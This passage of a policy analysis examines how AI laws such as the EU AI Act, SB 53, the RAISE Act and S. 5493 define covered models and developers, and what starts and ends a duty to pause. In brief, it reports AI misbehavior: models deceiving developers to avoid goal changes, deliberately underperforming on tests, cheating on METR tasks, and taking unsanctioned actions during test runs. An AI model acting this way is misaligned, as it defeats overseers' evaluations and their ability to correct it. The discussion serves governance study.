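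An early version of SB 1047 was designed to adjust for falling computing prices. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a test that required both 10²⁶ operations and a cost above $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million when the law took effect and the price of computing then halved, a developer could perform 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied. The threshold would rise without an amendment, which would spare smaller companies as computing got cheaper. But it would rise just as developers needed less compute to reach a given ability, so the law would stop covering dangerous models sooner than it would with a fixed threshold.

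### How many models the thresholds catch

A fixed threshold also catches more models each year, because more developers can afford to cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, give median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. They also expect the yearly increase to grow. Raising the EU threshold tenfold would therefore cut the number of covered models by only about half. These are counts of models, however, and one company may train many of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US companies are at the frontier.

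The EU uses a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as one test of whether a model counts as general-purpose. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack. These counts give some idea of how much work a regulator would take on if it lowered the systemic-risk threshold to cover small, efficient models.

European governments have mostly pushed in the other direction. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Bengio, who signed the 2023 letter, was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026,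 though tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. The Commission's researchers have also studied a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). Reach would identify systems that many people depend on, but it can't be used for a model that is still in training.

### Distillation and computation during use

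A developer can get around a compute threshold by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's legislature anticipated this, and the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra. But the final version leaves distilled models out of the definition of a frontier model, as MultiState points out. If a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and distills it into one that takes 10²⁵, the act covers the large model but not the small one, even if the small one is almost as dangerous and many more people use it.

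Computation during use (inference) also weakens the thresholds. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which does better on many tasks when given more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They also cite OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's claim that this approach is comparable to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency, which would take more than ten years at a steady threefold improvement a year. Brown was describing his own company's method, and his figure is better treated as a sign that progress can come in jumps than as a measured rate.

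According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), this effect is limited because a model's results eventually stop improving as it gets more inference compute, and pushing past that plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it. Including inference in a legal threshold would still be difficult, because whether a system crossed it would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. A developer could comply on the day of release, and a customer could push the same system over the threshold a week later by using more inference compute. The paper suggests covering systems above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining compute, along with systems above some smaller threshold. The smaller threshold would need a further condition, such as heavy use of inference, or it would replace the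 larger one.

### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Distillation and longer inference, which have both become more prominent since she wrote, fit her argument well.

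Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but misjudges what thresholds can do. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models worth testing, not to determine which models are dangerous. Compute is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. They also say Hooker misdescribes existing regulations that already use thresholds this way.

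*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view, on the grounds that regulators ultimately want to limit risk, but a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk and training compute is an imperfect guide to capabilities. Compute should therefore decide which models get extra scrutiny, but it shouldn't feed directly into high-stakes decisions about whether a risk is acceptable.

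This defense works for the EU act and the state laws, where developers who cross the threshold must complete paperwork, testing and reporting. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money. The defense doesn't work for the pause in S. 5493, which would stop the training of any system at 10²⁵ operations, regardless of test results. Supporters of that pause need a separate argument, for example that no reliable tests exist yet and a crude limit is better than none until they do.

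Hooker's objection still matters when compute is used as a filter. A false alarm does little harm, but a model that the filter misses never reaches the testing stage. The filter becomes less useful as more of the strongest systems get their abilities from distillation and inference. The EU act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, but the California and New York laws don't address it.

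### Defining superintelligence by tests

A definition based on capability avoids the problems of counting operations, but a ban on developing superintelligence would then depend on predicting what a system will be able to do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, and that some may be impossible to determine until training ends or later. They also point out that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it.

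To turn the definition in S. 5493 into a test, a regulator would have to choose the tasks, the human comparison group and the score that counts as superintelligent. It would also have to set the test conditions, including how much time the model gets, which software tools it may use and how many copies may work together. Suppose the limit is 50 tasks out of 100, and a model passes 46 with one minute per task and 58 with an hour per task. Unless the law specifies the time, the developer and a prosecutor could each cite a test result to support opposite conclusions about whether the model is legal.

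The law also needs a rule for when to test. A regulator could require a test each time a training run doubles in size. A run that grew from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations would then face four tests after the starting point. Because a model might pass the limit between two tests, the score at which developers must take action would have to be set some way below the prohibited level.

The regulator would also need to guard against misleading results. If it published every question, developers could train models to do badly on them. It could instead keep the questions secret and publish only the kinds of tasks and the passing score, which would still give developers fair warning. A model that does badly on purpose is harder to guard against. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite early experiments in which models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers disagree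 about how far this predicts behavior outside the laboratory. If a model may have had a reason to score low, its low score is weaker evidence that it is safe.

The law could presume that every untested model above some amount of compute is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, which would remove much of the incentive to avoid testing. Developers of models above that threshold would have to test them, and whether a model is illegal would depend on the results. The EU act's presumption works similarly, but it leads to safety duties rather than a prohibition.

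### Revenue and affiliates

SB 53 and the RAISE Act divide the companies they cover into two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53, the California bill, originally set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

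Because the acts count affiliates' revenue, a rich company can't avoid being classed as large by moving its AI research into a subsidiary with no sales. The acts define an affiliate as anyone who controls the company, is controlled by it or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with $30 million in revenue would count as large if its parent company earned $50 billion. The outcome is less clear if the $50 billion company is instead an investor that owns 30 percent of the laboratory and supplies most of its chips, because the definitions don't explain what control means.

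A revenue threshold can also miss a well-funded company that has few sales. For example, a new laboratory might raise $3 billion and train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations before it has a product to sell. As a frontier developer, it would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a basic report when it released the model. But it wouldn't need a safety framework, even though it would have more money to spend than many companies with large sales. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have treated it as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. Spending on computation is more closely tied than revenue to the activity that creates the risk, although outsiders can check a public company's revenue more easily.

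New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI, and Empire AI, a research consortium, regardless of how much they spend. This protects scholars from rules written for companies, but a university's model would be no safer than an identical one from a business. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

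### Modifiers and publishers of open weights

A company that builds on someone else's model may never use enough computation to count as a developer itself. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that businesses that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act.

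Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if the change uses more than one third of the compute that went into the original. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵. Freshfields explains that a business that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses one third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other. The rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that fine-tuning by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a provider can't shed its duties by calling an update a new model.

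According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will stay below the limit, and anyone who exceeds it normally has to document only their own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, they take on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The limit protects small businesses but is a poor measure of danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pretraining compute. For the 3.6 × 10²⁵ model, that is at most 3.6 × 10²³ operations, or 3 percent of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. Someone who used light fine-tuning to remove a model's refusal to help with weapons would stay far below the limit. The early version of SB 1047 set a fixed limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model, which would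 not have covered this person either.

US state law leaves another gap when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and neither company has done so alone. On the more natural reading, the law would cover neither company, even though the finished model is above the threshold. In Europe, the first company would still have duties because its own model passed 10²⁵, but the second company's addition would fall below the one-third threshold.

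Publishing a model's weights is a form of deployment under the state acts, since it makes the model available for others to use, copy or modify. A publisher that trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations therefore has the same duties as a company that sells access. But the publisher can't fix or withdraw copies that have already been downloaded, so a duty to keep the model safe after release has much less effect. Legislators who want equal protection have to impose more of the duties before release.

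A pause can also apply to people who download a model. S. 5493 would forbid anyone from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, and Llama 3 405B, an open model, was trained with well over 10²⁵ operations. Unless the bill makes an exception, a graduate student who fine-tuned a copy could break the law without having trained a large model. A drafter could avoid this by limiting the ban to modifications that use more than a set amount of compute, but this would allow some harmful ones.

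### Owners of data centers and chips

Duties could also fall on the companies that own the machines. S. 4214 does this by banning the construction of AI data centers, but owners could have lighter duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests reports on how data centers are used, risk assessments, and approval before training. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, so it can make the hardware calculation and report a run that appears to exceed a threshold. Officials could use that report to check the developer's own figure.

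The owner often won't know what a customer is using the chips for. Sixty-five days of heavy use could be spent training one large model, training twenty small ones or answering questions from millions of users. A developer could also split a run among several providers so that none of them sees a reportable total. An owner's report would therefore give a regulator reason to question the developer, but wouldn't prove a breach.

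*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that controls on computing could concentrate power over a technology that many people need. It recommends limiting the controls to specialized AI chips so that fewer consumers are affected. It also predicts that cheaper hardware and better software will weaken many of these controls over time. Binding the owners helps with verification but doesn't stop thresholds from going out of date.

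### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a company's spending the main test. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would be accountable for its risky activities as a whole, including how it guards trade secrets, vets employees and uses models internally.

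They compare AI with banking. Regulators approve drugs one product at a time because a drug does not change after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as an institution because one failure in its internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A widely used AI system is more like a bank because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it. Some of the worst failures may not involve a covered model. A foreign spy might steal a method that makes training far cheaper, or hundreds of small models working together might do what one large model can't.

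The approach also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as new. A company could report important new abilities at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to increase them, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

The obvious way for a company to avoid such a law is to split its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one in banking, bankruptcy and labor law, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few developers. A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their proposal would then not be enough and that they have no very good answer for regulating those companies, though they think the leading developers would still need special rules.

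Their sample wording counts only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with reasoning comparable to or better than typical human thinking. This brings back some of the uncertainty about capability that they criticize in other definitions. A company could argue that half its budget went to narrow tools. The wording is still easier to apply than a definition of superintelligence, because a court can find evidence of an aim in budgets and plans before training starts.

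A spending test would identify which companies must obey a pause, but the law would still have to specify which of their activities must stop, probably by reference to compute or capability. A company that spends $1 billion on AI also fixes bugs, runs safety experiments and serves customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan had duties other than a pause in mind, from disclosure to supervision as strict as that of nuclear power plants. They also allow for a mixed test, such as one that covers any company with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and then regulates the company as a whole. SB 53 already does this in part, since it covers companies based on their models and some of its duties concern the company's management.

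### A small laboratory with one very capable model

Two imaginary developers show how much the choice matters. The first is a laboratory with $20 million in revenue and a $90 million yearly budget. It used distillation and clever methods to train a model with only 8 × 10²⁴ operations that hacks as well as the best in the world. The second is a company with $5 billion in revenue and $2 billion in AI research spending, whose model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and is mediocre at everything.

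| Definition | Small laboratory, dangerous model | Large company, mediocre model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not presumed to have systemic risk, but the Commission could designate the model | Presumed to have systemic risk, but the company could rebut this |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Covered, with all the duties of a large developer |
| Pause in S. 5493 | Not covered | Covered |
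| Spending above $1 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Test of hacking ability | Covered, if someone runs the test | Not covered |

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have come closer to covering the laboratory. Its definition of a frontier model could have included the distilled model if that model cost more than $5 million to train. But the laboratory would not have been a large developer, because it had not spent $100 million on computation.

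California's legislators acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might then require another law. That is reasonable for a transparency law, since missing one laboratory means missing one set of reports. A ban on dangerous systems has less room for error, because a single developer outside the law could build a system that is banned for everyone else.

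A legislator could lower the compute threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. This would cover the laboratory but also many harmless models, and the threshold would have to be lowered again as methods improved. The law could instead keep a high threshold and let officials add individual models, as the EU act does. That would burden developers of harmless models much less, but officials would have to learn that a model exists before they could add it, and a laboratory below every threshold has no duty to tell them.

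## What should start and end a duty to stop?

Even a developer that knows the law covers it needs to know when it must stop work and when it may resume. Someone outside the company must be able to make both decisions, or at least check them, because a duty to stop is much like a voluntary promise if the company judges for itself whether that duty has begun.

### Four kinds of trigger

A law could start the duty to stop on a calendar date, when a training run reaches a set amount of compute, when tests find a dangerous capability, or after an incident.

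A date is the easiest trigger to verify, since nobody needs a company's records to know it has arrived. But it applies regardless of what each developer is doing, so it stops careful and careless companies alike. Legislators who choose a date must therefore argue that the whole industry is unsafe. The pause in S. 5493, which would begin immediately for every system above its compute threshold, rests on that argument.

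A regulator can check a compute total against a data center's records of chip use and predict when it will reach the trigger. A cluster of 16,000 chips that together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 181 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, which leaves plenty of time to send an inspector.

A capability trigger takes much more preparation. An outside tester needs access to the model, a named test, fixed conditions and a score that counts as dangerous. Even access is uncertain where testing is voluntary. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found the other elements missing from OpenAI's proposal for regulating frontier AI, which specified the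 preemption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing.

An incident trigger needs a definition, a duty to report and an investigator who can read the developer's logs. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, note that the harmful events of summer 2026 happened during research and testing, before the companies had released the models. A trigger limited to released products would have missed them all. They also cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. If each of these stopped training, training might never resume. A trigger limited to deaths, however, would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation lists four events that closely match the state laws' definition of a critical safety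 incident, and it is unclear under either whether the July break-ins would qualify.

Incident triggers can also discourage testing, because a developer that had to stop after each unsanctioned action would have a reason to run fewer tests. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, reports that the UK institute recorded 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. A drafter could limit the trigger to actions that reach systems outside the test environment, and let the owners of those systems report these actions too.

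US officials have already suspended access to two models without relying on any of these triggers. According to Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos and Claude Fable to a small group of organizations in early June 2026. The Commerce Department suspended access within days under export controls, then restored it three weeks later. Officials can act this fast when they don't have to prove that anyone crossed a threshold, but companies then can't predict what will start or end a suspension. Demis Hassabis said the episode convinced him that Washington needed a standing body for such decisions.

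### One model, three test results

Even a named test can give an unclear result. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR reported that the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

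If a law required developers to stop training any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, training GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by the first figure and illegal by the other two. A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It succeeds honestly eight times, passes by cheating five times and fails seven times.

| Treatment of the five cheating attempts | Success rate | Is the horizon above 40 hours? |
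|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 8 of 20, or 40 percent | No |
| Leave them out | 8 of 15, or 53 percent | Yes |
| Count them as successes | 13 of 20, or 65 percent | Yes |

A model that cheated hasn't shown that it can do the task, which supports counting the attempt as a failure. But the developer would then have an incentive to leave the cheating in place, because it would lower the model's score and keep it under the limit. Counting the attempts as successes removes that incentive but overstates what the model can do. A better rule might count cheating as a failure when measuring the time horizon and set a separate limit on how often a model may cheat. Legislators or a regulator would have to choose the rule before the test.

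### A threshold on automated research

In its August 2026 response to the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter, IFP found good evidence that AI is taking over more of the work of AI research, but much less evidence about how much this speeds up progress. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that capabilities had begun to grow faster with its Mythos models, while independent benchmarks by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration. IFP also found the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy and proposed a two-part conditional definition.

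Someone first specifies which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them based on careful analysis. A company that exceeds a threshold then gets incentives to shift resources away from that research. It could use those resources to spread existing AI more widely, by running models for users and developing new applications. It could also use them to make further automation safer, by working on the models themselves or on society's defenses.

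Suppose a company uses 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for automated research and crosses a threshold. It might move 20,000 of those 30,000 to serving customers and safety research. All 100,000 chips would still be running, and IFP expects capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

The conditional form has a political advantage. People disagree about pacing partly because they disagree about how far automation will go, and IFP thinks a concrete threshold could help them compromise. Someone who expects progress to stall gives up little by accepting a limit they don't think companies will ever reach. But IFP didn't specify the threshold, and it proposed incentives, which a company can decline. To turn the proposal into a duty, a legislator would have to choose a measure of automation and set a penalty.

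The measure would be hard to supply because the companies hold most of the evidence. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Freedom Bunker reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI doing AI research, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. A regulator could demand the full evidence, but outsiders would still have trouble checking its decision.

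IFP also set five criteria for policies to adopt in the near term, before anyone knows whether a threshold will be necessary. They should:

1. focus on serious and irreversible harms
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible
3. bring benefits even if automated research and its risks turn out to be unlikely
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries
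5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

IFP's 23 recommendations are mostly preparatory. They include giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, at least $84 million a year and having it write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. A moratorium on data centers fails the second criterion, and IFP cites it as an ill-considered measure that politicians might adopt if they waited for a crisis. Any pause that binds only one country, including the one in S. 5493, would have trouble meeting the fourth criterion.

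### Amodei's outline

Amodei's November essay covers more than IFP's threshold does, and its five principles would be mandatory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic delays pretraining of next AI model by over six weeks, CEO proposes five principles of regulation") and Stanton describe them in detail:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
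2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks. The government could block a release, or internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
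5. **Pacing.** Officials could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

The second principle has a broad trigger, "unacceptable risk", and Amodei would use a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The fifth would apply only if officials found both a capability and a missing safeguard, so a developer could keep training a dangerous model as long as the safeguards kept pace with the model's capabilities.

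Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. That trigger might force officials to wait until a disaster was close. Amodei has promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock suggested testing that promise by writing the bill and asking Anthropic whether it supports it.

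The waiting period is the most specific part of the outline. A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve the capabilities of future frontier models for 60 to 90 days, which would give human researchers time to study it first. A qualified agency could later lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a complete pause, so he needed to draw a line somewhere between ordinary use of AI in research and models that build their successors without any human involvement. He thinks fully automated development of this kind may become possible soon and would be dangerous for any company to attempt.

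Since the ban covers only work on improving capabilities, safety research could continue. Anthropic makes the same exemption in its 14-day trial, which applies to each model that advances the frontier. Mynavi News reports that once Anthropic confirms a model is safe to use internally, it will use the model for security and safety research during the two weeks. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

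### What a waiting period limits

If each model helps build the next, the shortest possible time between generations is the wait plus the time it takes to develop and train the successor. If development and training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year (365 ÷ 90).

| Wait | Most generations a year, ignoring training time | If training takes 60 days | If training takes 10 days |
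|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| 14 days | 26.1 | 4.9 | 15.2 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

If training a model takes 60 days, Anthropic's 14-day wait makes little difference. If AI research cut the training time to 10 days, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of generations by about 90 percent. The limit therefore matters most in the situation that worries Amodei, when models can produce successors quickly. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

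The 90-day wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves. Four generations in a year would raise an ability 16-fold if each doubled it, or 10,000-fold if each increased it tenfold. The wait also doesn't limit a company to four models a year. If a company ran three lines of development and finished a model in one of them each month, every model would wait 90 days, but a new one would become available for research every month after the first three months. A legislator could prevent this by applying the wait to the company's research as a whole instead of to each model.

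The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also gives developers room to avoid the rule. If it meant a 20 percent gain on some index, a company could produce four models in a row, each 15 percent better than the last, and raise its score by about 75 percent without triggering a wait. A drafter could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that had completed a wait.

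The law would also have to specify when the wait begins. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, and a partly trained version may already be good enough to help with research. Beginning the wait when the developer gives the regulator a finished copy would fix the date, but the law would still have to bar the use of earlier copies. Deciding what counts as safety work is harder. A tool that finds errors in training data might make the next model both safer and more capable, and the developer would describe it as safety research.

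### Is the wait too short or too long?

Supporters of a ban think the proposal would barely slow the companies down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six generations separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from the point at which humans lose control. Anthropic's trial, at 14 days per generation, would then delay that point by 84 days. A 90-day wait per generation would delay it by 540 days, or about a year and a half. He calls even six generations an optimistic guess, and thinks Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

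Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to approving models one at a time. According to Common Dreams, they argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on as before with official approval.

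Amodei can reply that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that officials could block a dangerous model under the second and fifth principles no matter how long the wait had been. This reply is weaker against Westover and Sheffield, who consider the tests that both powers depend on unreliable. There is some evidence that a short delay can be useful. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. However, this is the company's own count, and it is easier to fix security flaws in six weeks than to make a model reliably do what its developers intend.

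Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the largest companies would end up writing the rules. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson had made a similar complaint in September about AI companies that lobbied for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", according to Mondaq.

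Amodei's defined administrative process partly addresses the first complaint, although he hasn't said who would review the agency's decisions. As for competition, the wait would affect a new company trying to overtake the leaders, though no more than it affected the leaders, and it would not affect a small company that builds products on existing models.

A wait that binds every company preserves the gaps between them, though some critics also worry about the time lost. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's remark that six weeks is "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one company finishes a model on January 1 and another on March 1, a 90-day wait lets them use the models in research from April 1 and May 30 respectively, which keeps the first company two months ahead.

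Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If each wait delayed US companies by a full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up almost all of a 12-month one. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited. Amodei would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centers and making it harder to steal or copy US models. His case for a domestic speed limit therefore depends partly on export controls that Congress would also have to tighten.

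### How companies' own triggers have fared

Several companies have written triggers into their safety frameworks, often as if-then commitments, in which the company promises to add a safeguard or stop if a model shows a certain capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, acknowledged that these commitments were often vague and poorly justified, but defended them as early versions that companies could test and improve. Most frameworks still leave the decision to pause to the company.

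Revision can also weaken a commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may only let a less careful one take the lead. But the commitment now applies least when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners. A statute would remove this excuse for not pausing because it would bind competitors too.

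OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for the most dangerous capabilities. On September 1, 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, but restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI had paused some training in August, so it could argue that its safeguards had caught up. Still, the company set the threshold, ran the process and decided that its restrictions were sufficient. Under a statute with the same threshold, a regulator would have decided whether the restrictions were sufficient.

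The six-week delay in pretraining shows that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without a trigger. The company said no security incident had prompted the delay. It promised to wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January, but only Anthropic will judge whether they are. According to Global News' *Anthropic CEO looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, pressure from investors and competitors explains the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

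State laws that enforce company frameworks may not cover every promise a company makes. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California's attorney general could have trouble enforcing a commitment to pause that appeared only in the policy.

### What could end a pause

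The choice of exit condition determines who can end a pause, and whether it continues or lapses if nobody acts.

| Exit condition | Who could certify it | How the pause might become permanent | How it might end too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Anyone with a calendar | Legislators keep renewing it | The term expires before safeguards are ready |
| Working regulator | A court or an official, if the law defines "working" | A president leaves posts empty | A president's appointees rush out weak rules |
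| New statute | Congress | Congress can't agree on one | Congress gives in to pressure from companies |
| Safety case | A regulator or licensed assessor | No developer can meet the standard | The assessor accepts weak evidence |
| "Broad scientific consensus" | Nobody, unless the law names a body | A minority of experts keeps objecting | The government chooses a compliant panel |

A fixed term gives companies the most certainty, but legislators have to guess how long the safety work will take. A one-year term on the gain-of-function pause of 2014 would have expired more than two years before the policy that replaced it was ready. A longer term reduces this risk but keeps companies waiting if the work finishes early.

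Waiting for a regulator or a new statute avoids the guess, but neither is evidence that AI has become safer. A new department could have a full staff and clear rules while researchers still had no reliable way to control advanced models. S. 5493 partly deals with this by requiring companies to get approval once the pause is over. S. 4214 would leave the decision to Congress, which could end the moratorium as part of a bargain over something else.

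A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one to end a pause ties the ending to the danger itself, and can let one developer resume while others wait. The weakness is that someone has to judge the argument, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. If Westover and Sheffield are right about the state of the science, an honest assessor might have to reject every safety case for now. The pause would then continue for everyone, as it did for experiments that needed NIH's highest level of biological containment.

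The 2025 statement on superintelligence makes broad scientific consensus one of its two conditions for lifting a prohibition, but a law would need a procedure for deciding whether that consensus exists. Congress might ask the National Academy of Sciences to appoint 15 experts and require 12 of them to agree that development could proceed safely. Four dissenters could prolong the prohibition indefinitely. If eight votes were enough, the pause could end while nearly half the panel still thought development was unsafe, which few people would call a consensus. The choice of panelists might matter more than the number of votes required, since researchers already disagree about whether anyone could build superintelligence safely.

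A drafter can combine these conditions. For example, a pause might last at least six months, then end for any developer whose safety case the regulator accepts, and expire for everyone after three years unless Congress renews it. Amodei's wait combines a fixed term of 90 days with an agency's power to extend it. Without a maximum, the agency could extend the wait to several years, which would be close to the pause he opposes. The law could cap each extension and require the agency to publish its reasons.

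The rule for what happens when Congress does nothing may matter most. In the Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill. That means 41 opponents can end a pause that expires automatically by blocking its renewal, while 41 supporters can keep a pause that lasts until repealed, even after most senators have turned against it. Congress could reduce the minority's power by writing a fast-track vote into the act, letting a simple majority in each chamber extend or end the pause, though the president could still veto the result.

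## Should a statute fix the details or delegate them?

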